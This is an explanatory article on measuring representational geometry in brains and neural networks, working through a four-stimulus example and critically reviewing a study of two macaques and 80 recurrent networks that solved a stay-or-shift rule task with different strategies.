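# Using representational geometry to tell apart strategies that behave identically on a task

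## Strategies, representations and the measures of their geometry

Representational geometry is the arrangement of the activity patterns that a brain or an artificial neural network produces in response to different inputs, with each pattern treated as a point in a space. One reason neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers measure it is to find out how a system solves a task when they can't tell from its answers alone.

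Suppose that on each trial a subject sees a red circle, a blue circle, a red triangle or a blue triangle, and has to press the left button for circles and the right button for triangles. The subject can memorise the button for each of the four stimuli, as in a lookup table, or follow a rule that uses shape and ignores colour. With practice, both methods earn a perfect score. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about laboratory tasks in general. A subject can learn a map from stimuli to responses by rote, or can exploit structure across the stimulus attributes, and the scores may be equal. A *strategy* here is the way a system gets from input to response, as distinct from the responses it gives.

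If the subject next sees a green circle, the rule gives "left", but the lookup table has no entry for it, and we cannot predict from the earlier scores which button the subject will press. The rule and the table agree on the tested inputs, but they are different functions if a function is the complete assignment of responses to inputs, including untried ones.

Two systems can also give the same output for every possible input and still work differently. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who apply the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis to neural networks, use the example of a cash register. The register computes addition, but it may represent the numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and each notation needs its own procedure. In decimal, for example, the register adds the last digits first and carries whenever a sum reaches ten. A decimal register and a binary one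 therefore work differently inside but print the same total for any pair of prices.

This distinction limits what we can learn from a system's internal activity. When two systems agree only on the tested inputs, their internal activity may help predict how their answers will differ on untested inputs. Two systems that compute the same function will give the same answers on every input, however different their internal activity, although they may still differ in speed or in what happens when a component breaks.

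### Conditions as points

At any moment, the activity of N recorded neurons, or of N units in an artificial network, is a list of N numbers. This list is a point in the *activity space*, which has one axis per neuron or unit. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The researcher averages the activity over all trials of each *condition*, which is one combination of the task's variables, such as a red circle, and collects the averages in a matrix with one pattern per condition. Each pattern is a point in the activity space and is the system's *representation* of that condition. The *geometry* is the arrangement of these points relative to one another, ignoring any rotation of the whole set.

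Geometric measures that ignore rotation don't show which neuron does what, because a rotation mixes the neurons' axes. This loss is often acceptable because single neurons in many brain areas respond to random-looking mixtures of variables (*mixed selectivity*), and structure that can't be found in individual neurons may be clear across the population.

Most of the measures below are based on a *linear readout*, which multiplies the activity of each neuron by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. In the activity space, this means projecting every point onto one direction and dividing the space in two with a flat surface, a *hyperplane*. If some hyperplane puts all circles on one side and all triangles on the other, shape is *linearly decodable*. Linear readouts are appealing because one downstream neuron, or one unit in the next layer, can perform roughly this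 computation in a single step.

The four stimuli of the button task make a convenient example. Let x = +1 stand for a circle and x = −1 for a triangle, y = +1 for red and y = −1 for blue. Three neurons respond to the stimuli, with activity measured from its average so that it can be negative, and the pattern for each stimulus is

r(x, y) = (x, y, c·xy).

The first neuron responds to shape and the second to colour. The third responds to the combination, with activity c for a red circle or a blue triangle and −c for the other two stimuli. When c = 0, the third neuron's activity is always 0 and the four points are the corners of a square. When c = 1, they are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, with every pair 2√2 apart. A readout that uses only the first neuron gives the correct button press every time for any value of c, so changing c changes the geometry but not the behaviour on these four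 stimuli.

### Counting dimensions

The square lies in a plane and the tetrahedron does not, which suggests measuring dimensionality first. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) distinguishes several meanings of the word. *Ambient* dimensionality is N, the number of neurons. *Embedding* dimensionality is the number of straight axes needed to hold the points, or in practice most of their variance. *Intrinsic* dimensionality is the number of independent variables needed to locate a point on the structure. A ring has an intrinsic dimensionality of one, since an angle is enough to locate any point on it. Its embedding dimensionality is two if it lies flat and three or more if it is twisted like a bent elastic band. In one experiment that the paper reviews, the activity of head-direction cells in the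 thalamus of mice formed such a ring, with the animal's heading as the angle, and the ring twisted through many more than two dimensions.

In the four-stimulus example, shape and colour also determine each point's position, since the third coordinate is a function of the first two. If x and y could vary continuously, the points would fill a saddle-shaped sheet with an intrinsic dimensionality of two and, for any nonzero c, an embedding dimensionality of three. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that intrinsic dimensionality reflects what information a population holds and embedding dimensionality reflects how the circuit processes it, but they acknowledge that nobody knows the general principles behind embedding dimensionality.

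Researchers often estimate the embedding dimensionality with the *participation ratio*. It starts from the covariance matrix of the activity, whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … give the variance along each of the perpendicular principal axes of the cloud of points:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the participation ratio (PR) as a soft count. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is exactly D. One more tiny eigenvalue raises PR only slightly but increases the rank of the matrix by one. For the four stimuli, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and c², so PR = (2 + c²)² / (2 + c⁴). PR is therefore 2 for the square (c = 0), 3 for the tetrahedron (c = 1) and about 2.45 at c = 0.5.

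### What a readout can separate, and what carries over

A *dichotomy* is a division of the conditions into two groups, and it is *balanced* when the groups are of equal size. Four conditions allow three balanced dichotomies. One separates circles from triangles, another separates red from blue, and the third separates the red circle and the blue triangle from the blue circle and the red triangle. The third is the exclusive-or, or XOR, because a stimulus belongs to the second group if it is a circle or red but not both. In the example's symbols, the two groups are xy = +1 and xy = −1.

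*Shattering dimensionality* is the average accuracy of linear decoders over all balanced dichotomies. With m conditions there are D = ½·m! / ((m/2)!)² of these, which makes 3 for four conditions and 35 for eight, and

SD = (accuracy₁ + … + accuracy_D) / D.

On the square, no straight line separates the XOR groups, because each group occupies two diagonally opposite corners. Averaging accuracy over the three dichotomies, with XOR scored at chance, gives (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83. Any c above zero lifts one diagonal above the other, so a plane can separate the groups and the average rises to 1. This happens even at c = 0.1, where the participation ratio is only 2.02. The two measures of dimensionality can therefore differ sharply, at least without noise.

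A high value means flexibility: a readout can learn nearly any new assignment of buttons to stimuli. It is no guide to what happens with conditions that the readout has never met. For that, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, introduced *cross-condition generalisation performance*, or CCGP, in work on recordings from monkeys. The researcher trains a linear decoder for one variable on some of the conditions and tests it on the conditions left out:

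CCGP = average, over the choices of training conditions, of the accuracy on the conditions left out.

They call a variable *abstract* when its CCGP is well above what a random arrangement of the points would give. A *disentangled* representation, of which the square is the simplest case, codes several variables along separate directions, and each direction stays the same whatever the values of the other variables.

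The calculation for shape takes a few lines. Train on the red stimuli alone, (1, 1, c) for the circle and (−1, 1, −c) for the triangle. The best boundary lies halfway between them, and its readout direction is (1, 0, c). Apply this to the blue circle, (1, −1, −c), and the result is 1 − c²; for the blue triangle it is −(1 − c²). As long as c is below 1 both signs are correct and CCGP is perfect. At c = 1 both blue stimuli fall exactly on the boundary and the decoder can only guess. (Bernardi and colleagues average over every choice of training conditions. With just four stimuli some choices would pair a red circle with a blue triangle and so confound shape with colour, which is why the example leaves out one colour at a time, as Fascianelli and colleagues do in theirs.)

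The same calculation shows how geometry might forecast untrained behaviour. When a decoder is trained only on red stimuli, "circle against triangle" and XOR are the same dichotomy, so training on either label produces the same decoder. The geometry then determines how it classifies blue stimuli: by shape when c is below 1, which gets every one wrong by the XOR standard, and by XOR when c is above 1. No score on the red stimuli could distinguish these cases. The forecast assumes that the system's own readout is something like a linear decoder and learned from the same restricted set of conditions.

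The *parallelism score* gets at the same property without training a decoder. Pair each condition on one side of a dichotomy with a condition on the other, draw the vector from one to the other, scale it to length one, and average the cosines of the angles between these coding vectors v₁, v₂, …:

PS = the largest average of vᵢ·vⱼ (i ≠ j) over all ways of pairing the conditions.

The measure takes the maximum over pairings because the researcher may not know which pairing is natural, and eight conditions allow 24 pairings. In the example, the coding vector for shape is (2, 0, 2c) among red stimuli and (2, 0, −2c) among blue stimuli, so the cosine between the two vectors is (1 − c²)/(1 + c²). The cosine is 1 for the square (c = 0), 0.6 at c = 0.5, and 0 for the tetrahedron (c = 1), where the alternative pairing also gives 0.

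| | c = 0 (square) | c = 0.5 | c = 1 (tetrahedron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2 | 2.45 | 3 |
| Parallelism score for shape | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| CCGP for shape | 100% | 100% | 50% (chance) |
| XOR linearly decodable | no | yes | yes |
| Shattering dimensionality | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |

The middle column matters most because a moderately bent square is both high-dimensional and abstract, properties that look like opposites if one compares only the square and the tetrahedron. Bernardi and colleagues also found this combination in an artificial network trained on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. In the last hidden layer, a linear decoder could recover practically all 35 balanced dichotomies of the digits, with a shattering dimensionality of 0.96. Only the two dichotomies that the network was trained to report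 had a CCGP beyond that of random geometries, a difference that ordinary decoding would have missed.

A representation can be abstract even if it discards some variables. A system that discarded colour would put both circles at one point and both triangles at another. Shape would have perfect CCGP, the participation ratio would be 1, and neither colour nor XOR would be decodable.

A more general description is the *representational similarity matrix*, or RSM, a table of the similarities between the activity patterns for every pair of inputs. With the dot product as the measure of similarity,

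Sᵢⱼ = rᵢ·rⱼ.

Many researchers divide each entry by the lengths of the two patterns, which turns it into a cosine. Before this division, a stimulus in the example has similarity 2 + c² with itself, −c² with a stimulus that shares one of its two attributes, and c² − 2 with the one that shares neither. For the square these values are 2, 0 and −2, so the table shows that a red circle has more in common with a blue circle than with a blue triangle. For the tetrahedron they are 3, −1 and −1, so the table shows only that the four stimuli differ.

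Rotating the activity space leaves the matrix unchanged, and two systems with different numbers of neurons yield matrices of the same size, so researchers can compare a monkey's matrix, entry by entry, with a network's. This comparison is called representational similarity analysis. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that the pairwise distances are enough to predict how well a linear decoder can separate any dichotomy. Without noise, then, all the other measures can be computed from the dot-product RSM, and they differ in which part of it they summarise.

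### What noise and sampling change

Neural responses to the same stimulus vary somewhat from trial to trial, so each condition becomes a cloud of points, as Chung and Abbott (2021) explain in *Neural population geometry*. Because of this spread, the room on either side of a plane separating two groups matters more than whether such a plane exists. (Measures based on manifold capacity, which concerns how many of these clouds a linear readout can separate, fit better with the discussion of image classifiers.)

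Suppose each of the three neurons in the example has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the decoders are fitted to the centres of the resulting clouds of responses. On the square, a shape decoder trained on red stimuli gets 98 per cent of blue trials right, and XOR decoding stays at chance. On the tetrahedron, the shape decoder gets 50 per cent of blue trials right, and XOR decoding is 98 per cent accurate. At c = 0.5, shape decoding across colours is 91 per cent accurate and XOR decoding 84 per cent, so both abilities survive, but with a trade-off that the noise-free table doesn't show. At c = 0.1, where the noise-free shattering dimensionality was already perfect, XOR decoding is only 58 per cent accurate.

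Noise can also make decoding results misleading. With more neurons than trials, a linear decoder can separate almost any labelling of its training trials, even a meaningless one. Researchers therefore score decoders on trials held back from training, a practice called cross-validation. In ordinary cross-validation the held-back trials come from the same conditions as the training trials, whereas CCGP tests the decoder on new conditions, which is much harder. Bernardi and colleagues compare scores against two controls. One shuffles the condition labels across trials. The other moves the clouds to random positions while keeping the shape of their noise and their overall spread. The second is the better control for abstraction because random positions usually still permit decoding, so the comparison isolates what a particular arrangement adds.

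The parallelism score can mislead because it uses only the centres of the clouds. Even when the coding directions are parallel, a decoder may fail to generalise because the left-out conditions lie so close together that noise swamps the difference between them, or because elongated clouds tilt its boundary so that it is no longer perpendicular to the line between the centres. Generalisation can also fail when the centres form a slanted parallelogram, even though its opposite sides are perfectly parallel.

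Noise affects the participation ratio most. Noise that is equal in all directions adds variance along every axis, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of transformer language models, warns that this pulls the estimate towards the ambient dimension. If the square is embedded in the activity of 100 neurons, each with the noise used above, the participation ratio of the single-trial activity is about 79, although the structure has only two dimensions.

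Small samples push the other way. Chun and colleagues show that for P stimuli and Q neurons drawn from a much larger population, the naive estimate follows approximately

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true),

provided all three quantities are large and the patterns are similar in length. A representation with a true value of 50, measured with 100 stimuli and 100 neurons, comes out at 25. Two laboratories could thus report different dimensionalities for the same brain area because one of them had better electrodes. Their correction leaves out the terms in which a stimulus or a neuron multiplies itself, the source of the sampling bias. To remove the noise, it multiplies activity from one presentation of the stimuli by activity from another, so that independent noise averages to zero. Two presentations are enough.

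### Rich and lazy learning

The geometry an artificial network ends up with depends heavily on how much training changes its hidden layers, the layers between input and output. In *lazy* learning the hidden representation stays close to its random start, and in *rich* learning training reshapes it to fit the task. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) demonstrates both with a small network that learns XOR. When the initial weights vary widely, the weights into the hidden layer barely change. They point in arbitrary directions and spread the inputs over a higher-dimensional space, where XOR becomes separable, much as it did with the third neuron in the four-stimulus example. Learning then consists mostly of finding a readout. When the initial weights are small, learning takes longer and all the weights change substantially, with those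 into the hidden layer coming to point at the four input types.

It may seem odd that a network can learn while its hidden representation stands almost still. The explanation in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is that in a very wide network many negligible changes add up to a large change in the output. The network f then behaves like its own linear approximation around the initial weights θ₀,

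f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

in which the gradient ∇f, taken with respect to the weights, acts as a fixed set of features. Width is not essential. A multiplier on the network's output has a similar effect, because a large multiplier lets tiny weight changes do the job and a small one forces the weights to travel. In an experiment first done by Chizat and colleagues in 2019, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. With a multiplier of 0.1 its weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three target units. With a multiplier of 30 they hardly moved, though the error still fell.

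*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between lazy and rich learning that depends on the absolute and relative size of the initial weights across layers, and finds that an intermediate setting generalises best for some tasks.

The difference matters for systems that agree only on the tested inputs. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), networks had to compute discrete answers from inputs on a continuous surface. Only rich networks generalised to unseen points of the surface, and they formed low-dimensional representations that ignored irrelevant inputs. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports a similar result for judging whether two symbols are equal. A rich network needed few training symbols, whereas a lazy one needed many and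 was sensitive to the size of the input. Both papers study small networks on tasks with a clean hidden structure, where one would expect learned features to help. Flesch and colleagues also list advantages of high-dimensional codes, which let a system learn a new decision rule quickly.

Lazy learning does not always produce the tetrahedron. A random expansion largely preserves the similarities among the inputs, so if shape and colour already lie along separate directions in the input, a lazy network keeps much of that structure. A report that two networks "have the same geometry" is also hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) compares rich and lazy networks that solve the same task. They looked nearly identical under Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of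 points to match another as closely as possible, but clearly different under a measure of the intrinsic geometry of the same representations.

### What a successful decoder leaves open

In work on artificial networks, the linear decoder is usually called a *linear probe*. It is a linear classifier of the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the network's frozen internal activity and training adjusts only W and b. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits the term "probe" to Alain and Bengio, who used such classifiers to track how information becomes easier to decode from layer to layer. The survey also distinguishes whether information is present from whether it can be decoded linearly. In the standard example, the retina's output must contain a visible object's identity, since the rest of the brain has no other source for it, but no linear readout of the retina can recover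 that identity.

Baker and colleagues distinguish information that a system carries, information that would help with its goals, information in a usable format, and information that actually affects what the system does. Linear decoding and representational similarity analysis give evidence about format, but neither can establish that the system uses the information. In the four-stimulus example, colour is perfectly decodable from the second neuron at every value of c, but a system that presses its buttons according to the first neuron never uses it. A brain also may not read its own activity linearly. Jazayeri and Ostojic see no prior reason to assume linear readout for the higher areas that support flexible thought, although the assumption is convenient for experimenters.

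Trained networks do carry unused information of this kind. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the judgement. A probe on one type of network still recovered tense from new sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. Replacing these with random starting vectors lowered the probe's accuracy on that type of network to about 61 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

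A probe may also succeed by using a property other than the one it is named for. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that relies on the identity of individual words, from which the category follows. Similarly, in the button task, a shape decoder trained only on red circles and blue triangles may be decoding colour.

To find out what a system uses, one has to interfere with it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with a probe for truthfulness in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's activity into thousands of features using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rebuilds each pattern from a few active features at a time. They then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them.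 The tops of the two lists overlapped by about 12 per cent. Removing features that were high on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for features high only on the probe list and 1 per cent for random features. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12 per cent for features high on both lists against 8.5 for those high only on the probe list. Probe alignment was therefore of some use as a guide, but it was a poor way to find the features that moved the answer.

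Such interventions are cruder in brains, where stimulation or inactivation tends to affect whole regions. Baker and colleagues note that even a clear effect may not settle the format of the information. They also describe a less invasive method, which is to change the stimulus and watch the behaviour. If a frog strikes at a cardboard cutout with the outline and movement of a worm just as it strikes at a worm, its prey detection presumably uses only the features that the two share. The inference fails if the odd stimulus triggers a different mechanism from the one used in ordinary hunting, and the same doubt applies to the green circle.

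## Two monkeys that perform a rule task equally well

Fascianelli and colleagues looked for a difference in strategy between two male rhesus monkeys with the same score on a task. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which the monkeys had learned to follow a rule that could change from trial to trial. Researchers who record from monkeys usually pool the animals' neurons or report only the results that the animals share. Fascianelli and colleagues instead analysed each monkey separately and found that the two sets of neurons represented the same conditions with different geometries. They then re-examined the monkeys' behaviour for differences they had missed.

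### The stay-or-shift task

On each trial the monkey fixed its gaze on a spot in the centre of a screen, with one target to the left and another to the right. After 1.5 seconds, one of four cues appeared at the centre for half a second. Two cues meant "stay" (choose the same target as on the previous trial) and two meant "shift" (choose the other one). The monkey had to keep its eyes on the centre for another 1 to 1.5 seconds, until the spot disappeared, and then look at a target. It received a drop of fluid for a correct choice.

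| Cue | Rule | Correct target after a left response | Correct target after a right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical grey rectangle | stay | left | right |
| Yellow square | stay | left | right |
| Horizontal grey rectangle | shift | right | left |
| Purple square | shift | right | left |

The eight answers in the last two columns belong to the eight conditions, which are the combinations of two rules, two cue shapes and two previous responses. These conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, called balanced dichotomies. Four of the dichotomies correspond to named variables: the rule, the cue shape, the previous response and the current response. The other 31 are mixtures. Because the researchers decoded all 35, they didn't have to guess in advance which variables the neurons would represent.

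Shape doesn't help the monkey choose a response, because a rectangle is as likely to mean "stay" as "shift". (Both rectangles were grey and both squares were coloured, so "shape" could equally be called "grey or not".) The rule is essential, but the two cues for each rule look nothing alike. A monkey could therefore succeed in at least two ways. It could treat the cues as four separate items and learn, for each one, which response to make after each previous response, as in a lookup table. Or it could translate the cue into "stay" or "shift" and apply that to its last response, which would make the vertical rectangle and the yellow square interchangeable.

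The scores don't distinguish these possibilities, because the two monkeys were about equally accurate (p = 0.93 for the difference). *Neural Correlates of Strategy Switching in the Macaque Orbital Prefrontal Cortex* (Fascianelli, Ferrucci and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same animals, reports 92 per cent accuracy for each.

### Two arrangements of the same conditions

The recordings came from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area on the side of the frontal lobe that many earlier experiments had linked to rules. They included 289 neurons from Monkey 1 and 262 from Monkey 2. The analysis kept only neurons with at least five correct trials in every condition, which left 205 from Monkey 1 and 188 from Monkey 2.

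At most 16 electrodes were in place at a time, so the neurons were never all recorded together. Fascianelli and colleagues therefore built artificial trials for each condition by taking each neuron's spike count from a randomly chosen trial of that condition and combining the counts into one pattern. This is common practice, but it removes any tendency of neurons to fluctuate together, which in a real brain can make a variable easier or harder to read out.

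The table gives the results for the last 300 milliseconds of the cue, when the animals differed most. "Abstract" again means that a linear decoder for the variable generalises to conditions it was not trained on.

| | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cue shape | abstract, with the highest CCGP | not linearly decodable |
| Rule | decodable but not abstract | abstract, with the highest CCGP |
| Current response | abstract | abstract |
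| Previous response | decodable but not abstract | not linearly decodable |
| Shattering dimensionality | higher | lower |

Fascianelli and colleagues call Monkey 1 more "visual" and Monkey 2 more "cognitive". Monkey 1's neurons grouped cues that look alike, while Monkey 2's grouped cues that mean the same thing. Almost any division of the conditions could be decoded from Monkey 1's neurons, which would suit a lookup-table strategy.

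The choice of time window affects how strong this contrast looks. Monkey 1 also developed an abstract code for the rule, but only after the cue had vanished. Both monkeys therefore had the code before they were allowed to move their eyes, though Monkey 2 had it sooner. A monkey that relied purely on a lookup table would have no obvious need for such a code, so the two may differ partly in how quickly they got from the cue to the rule.

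It would also be wrong to conclude that Monkey 2's neurons had discarded shape. A linear decoder that has to separate all the rectangles from all the squares at once may fail even when the neurons distinguish every rectangle from every square. Here is an invented arrangement in which this happens. The first coordinate gives the rule, and the second separates the shapes in opposite directions under the two rules:

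- vertical rectangle (stay): (1, ½)
- yellow square (stay): (1, −½)
- horizontal rectangle (shift): (−1, −½)
- purple square (shift): (−1, ½)

The rectangles lie on one diagonal and the squares on the other, so no straight line separates them. Among the stay cues, rectangles have a positive second coordinate and squares a negative one, and among the shift cues the signs are reversed. The sign of the two coordinates' product would give the shape in every case, but a linear readout can't multiply coordinates.

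Fascianelli and colleagues tested for this by decoding pairs of conditions separately, which amounts to using a nonlinear decoder on the whole set. They first reduced the noise with multidimensional scaling, which places the trials in a few dimensions (here three) while preserving the distances between them as closely as possible. They could then decode shape in Monkey 2 under both rules, though less accurately than in Monkey 1. Both monkeys' neurons therefore carried information about shape, but in different formats.

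The evidence that Monkey 2's neurons grouped the cues by meaning is less direct than the word "abstract" suggests. For each dichotomy, the researchers trained a decoder on three of the four conditions on each side, tested it on the remaining two, and averaged over the 16 possible choices. But every cue occurs in two conditions, once after a left response and once after a right one, so when the test included the vertical rectangle after a left response, the training set still contained the vertical rectangle after a right response. A decoder could classify the test conditions correctly by learning each cue separately, as long as the neural pattern for each cue didn't depend much on the previous response.

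Monkey 2's results are evidence against four unrelated cue patterns, because unrelated patterns would also have made shape linearly decodable. In the invented arrangement above, a rule decoder trained only on rectangles would also classify the squares correctly. But the direct test of a shared code is to train a decoder on rectangles and test it on squares, and the averaged CCGP doesn't show that result separately.

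The differences between the monkeys might also reflect where the electrodes were placed. All of Monkey 2's neurons lay above the principal sulcus, a groove that runs through the area. Of Monkey 1's 205 neurons, 106 lay above it and 99 below. Fascianelli and colleagues repeated the decoding for Monkey 1 with only the 106 upper neurons, whose sites matched those in Monkey 2, and the accuracies were comparable to those from the full set. Shape remained decodable, so the lower neurons don't explain that difference between the monkeys. The exception was the previous response, which was encoded mainly by the lower neurons. Its signal may be weak in Monkey 2 only because nobody recorded below the sulcus. This check covered ordinary decoding accuracy, but much of the contrast between the monkeys is in CCGP.

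### A second look at the behaviour

The neural difference was large enough that the researchers reanalysed the behavioural data from 65 sessions with Monkey 1 and 77 with Monkey 2. This time they grouped the trials by shape and rule, the two variables they had identified from the geometry. Accuracy still did not differ significantly between the groups in either animal, but reaction times did. Reaction time was measured from when the central spot disappeared to when the monkey's gaze reached the target.

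Monkey 1's reaction times differed between rectangles and squares, though the paper gives the p-value as 0.002 in the text and 0.02 in a figure caption. The difference between stay and shift trials fell just short of significance (p = 0.05). Monkey 2 showed the reverse pattern, with p = 10⁻¹⁰ for the rule and 0.28 for shape. In each monkey, the variable with the highest CCGP was also the one associated with its reaction times. This match is convincing for Monkey 2 but less so for Monkey 1, whose p-values for shape and rule are not far apart, especially if the caption is right.

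A regression on single trials compared the two animals more directly. It predicted reaction time from the three variables, each coded as +1 or −1, and from their pairwise products:

RT = ω₁·rule + ω₂·previous + ω₃·shape + ω₄·(rule × previous) + ω₅·(previous × shape) + ω₆·(rule × shape) + η.

The weight for shape, as a share of all the weights, was larger in Monkey 1, and the weight for the rule was larger in Monkey 2. But the model explained only 12 per cent of the variance in Monkey 1's reaction times and 18 per cent in Monkey 2's. The largest weight in both animals was for the product of rule and previous response. With stay coded as +1, that product is the side the monkey is about to look to, and a monkey may be slightly quicker to one side for reasons unrelated to strategy.

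The researchers fitted the model 100 times for each monkey, on random subsets of the same trials, and compared the two sets of 100 weights. The p-values for the difference were 10⁻³⁴ for both shape and rule, which is about what their test gives for any two sets of 100 numbers that don't overlap. These p-values therefore show that the difference was stable across subsets of trials, but not how large it was or whether other monkeys would show it.

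The reaction times were close in absolute terms. The 2020 paper, which used a somewhat different selection of trials, reports means of 300 to 302 milliseconds for Monkey 1 and 306 to 307 for Monkey 2, with standard deviations between 36 and 62. It also split the trials differently, by whether the rule had changed since the previous trial, and found differences of one or two milliseconds, which were not significant in either monkey.

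The geometry was useful because it singled out two ways of splitting the reaction times, so the researchers could test just those. The eight conditions allow 35 balanced splits, and more if the history of earlier trials is included. Testing all 35 without a prior hypothesis would require a stricter threshold, about 0.0014 under the usual Bonferroni correction, and Monkey 1's shape effect, at p = 0.002, would miss it. An attentive analyst could have thought of both splits without neural recordings, since shape and rule are obvious variables in this task, but Fascianelli and colleagues report that they had been unaware of the difference.

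### Eighty networks trained to one criterion

Two monkeys are too few to establish that geometry and reaction time are related, so the researchers trained 80 recurrent neural networks on a version of the task. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at every time step, so it can hold information over a delay. Each network had nine input units, for fixation, the shape and colour of the cue, and the previous response. A layer with fixed random weights expanded these inputs to 100 units, which fed 100 recurrent units. The outputs selected one of three actions: keep fixating, look left or look right.

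The networks learned by reinforcement, as the monkeys had. A correct choice earned a reward of +1, and a wrong choice or a broken fixation earned −1. All 80 networks had the same architecture and learning algorithm, but each started from different random weights and saw a different sequence of trials. Training stopped when a network completed at least 99 per cent of trials and chose correctly on at least 90 per cent of those. Some networks needed tens of thousands of trials to reach this level, and others needed hundreds of thousands.

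To place each network on a scale between the two monkeys, the researchers computed

Δ-decoding = accuracy(shape) − accuracy(rule),
Δ-CCGP = CCGP(shape) − CCGP(rule).

Positive values resemble Monkey 1 and negative values Monkey 2. For reaction times they used

ΔRT = |RT(rectangle) − RT(square)| − |RT(stay) − RT(shift)|,

which is positive when the network's reaction time depends more on shape than on the rule.

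Networks that needed more training tended more towards the rule. The correlation with the number of training trials was −0.52 for Δ-decoding and −0.48 for Δ-CCGP. The same two measures correlated with the reaction-time pattern at 0.35 and 0.39. These results are solid for 80 networks (the weakest has p = 0.001), but geometry accounts for only about 12 to 15 per cent of the variance in the reaction-time pattern, so it would poorly predict the pattern of any single network. The two networks that the paper examines in detail, whose geometry and reaction times closely resemble those of the two monkeys, come from the extremes of the range.

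The proposed explanation draws on lazy and rich learning. In the input, the two rectangles share an active unit for grey and the two squares share one for square, but two cues with the same rule share no active cue unit. The random expansion only partly distorts this arrangement. If a network happens to learn a working readout quickly, the arrangement can stay nearly unchanged, and shape remains prominent even though it is useless. Otherwise, the network's recurrent weights keep changing, and its activity comes to reflect the variables that determine the response.

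The networks also suggest how geometry might be connected to reaction time. For each cue, the researchers measured how far the population activity travelled between the cue and the response, and how fast it moved, which together determine the reaction time. In networks where shape was easier to decode, these two quantities differed more between rectangles and squares. Similarly, in networks where the rule was easier to decode, they differed more between the cues for one rule and the cues for the other.

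The model differs from the animals in some respects. Both example networks represented the previous response strongly, unlike the monkeys, probably because the networks received it as a fresh input with the cue, whereas the monkeys had to remember it. Some networks also responded faster for squares and others for rectangles. Fascianelli and colleagues aimed to reproduce only the grouping of the reaction times.

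The little that is known about the monkeys' training fits the model. Monkey 2 tended to repeat its last response and took longer to learn to switch between the rules. However, no data from the training period are available for analysis, and with only two animals, the one the model predicts to be the slower learner would be slower half the time by chance. Fascianelli and colleagues accept that the monkeys might have differed even after the same amount of training. They also mention a parallel from working memory research, where Tsuda, Richmond and Sejnowski (2023), in *Exploring strategy differences between humans and monkeys with recurrent neural networks*, related the strategies of monkeys and humans to two learning stages of one simple network.

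The correlation with training length could also reflect learning speed. Every network trained until it reached the same level of performance, so the slow learners trained longest. Comparing the networks therefore can't show whether a fast learner would have moved from shape to rule with more training.

Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) came closer to answering this in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, by recording from the same two macaques throughout learning, starting with their first session on a new task. A colour followed by a shape predicted whether a reward would come, according to an XOR rule, and the animals only had to keep looking at the screen. Early on, colour, shape and their XOR combination could all be decoded from the prefrontal neurons. Over weeks of sessions, colour and shape became harder to decode, the XOR variable did not, and the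 shattering dimensionality fell. As in the 80 networks, features that don't determine the outcome by themselves became less prominent with training. But these neurons began with something close to a random mixture of the variables, whereas the quick networks began with the structure of their inputs.

### From geometry to strategy

*What to do if N is two?* (Fries and Maris, 2021) discusses how much neurophysiologists can conclude from two animals. A statistical test across neurons or trials supports a conclusion about all the neurons or trials that could have been sampled from those particular animals. A conclusion about monkeys in general requires a test across monkeys, which needs at least five of them to have a reasonable chance of detecting an effect. Even when an effect is significant in each of two animals, one can infer only that it occurs in at least 18 per cent of the population.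 In the stay-or-shift study, each geometry appeared in only one animal, so the second monkey did not replicate the first.

Some claims need only one good example. Fries and Maris illustrate this with a talking dog, since a single one would show that dogs can talk. The study supports one such claim well, that two monkeys can reach the same accuracy with different prefrontal geometries. It also makes a general claim, that geometry is related to reaction time across individuals, but the evidence for this comes mostly from the networks.

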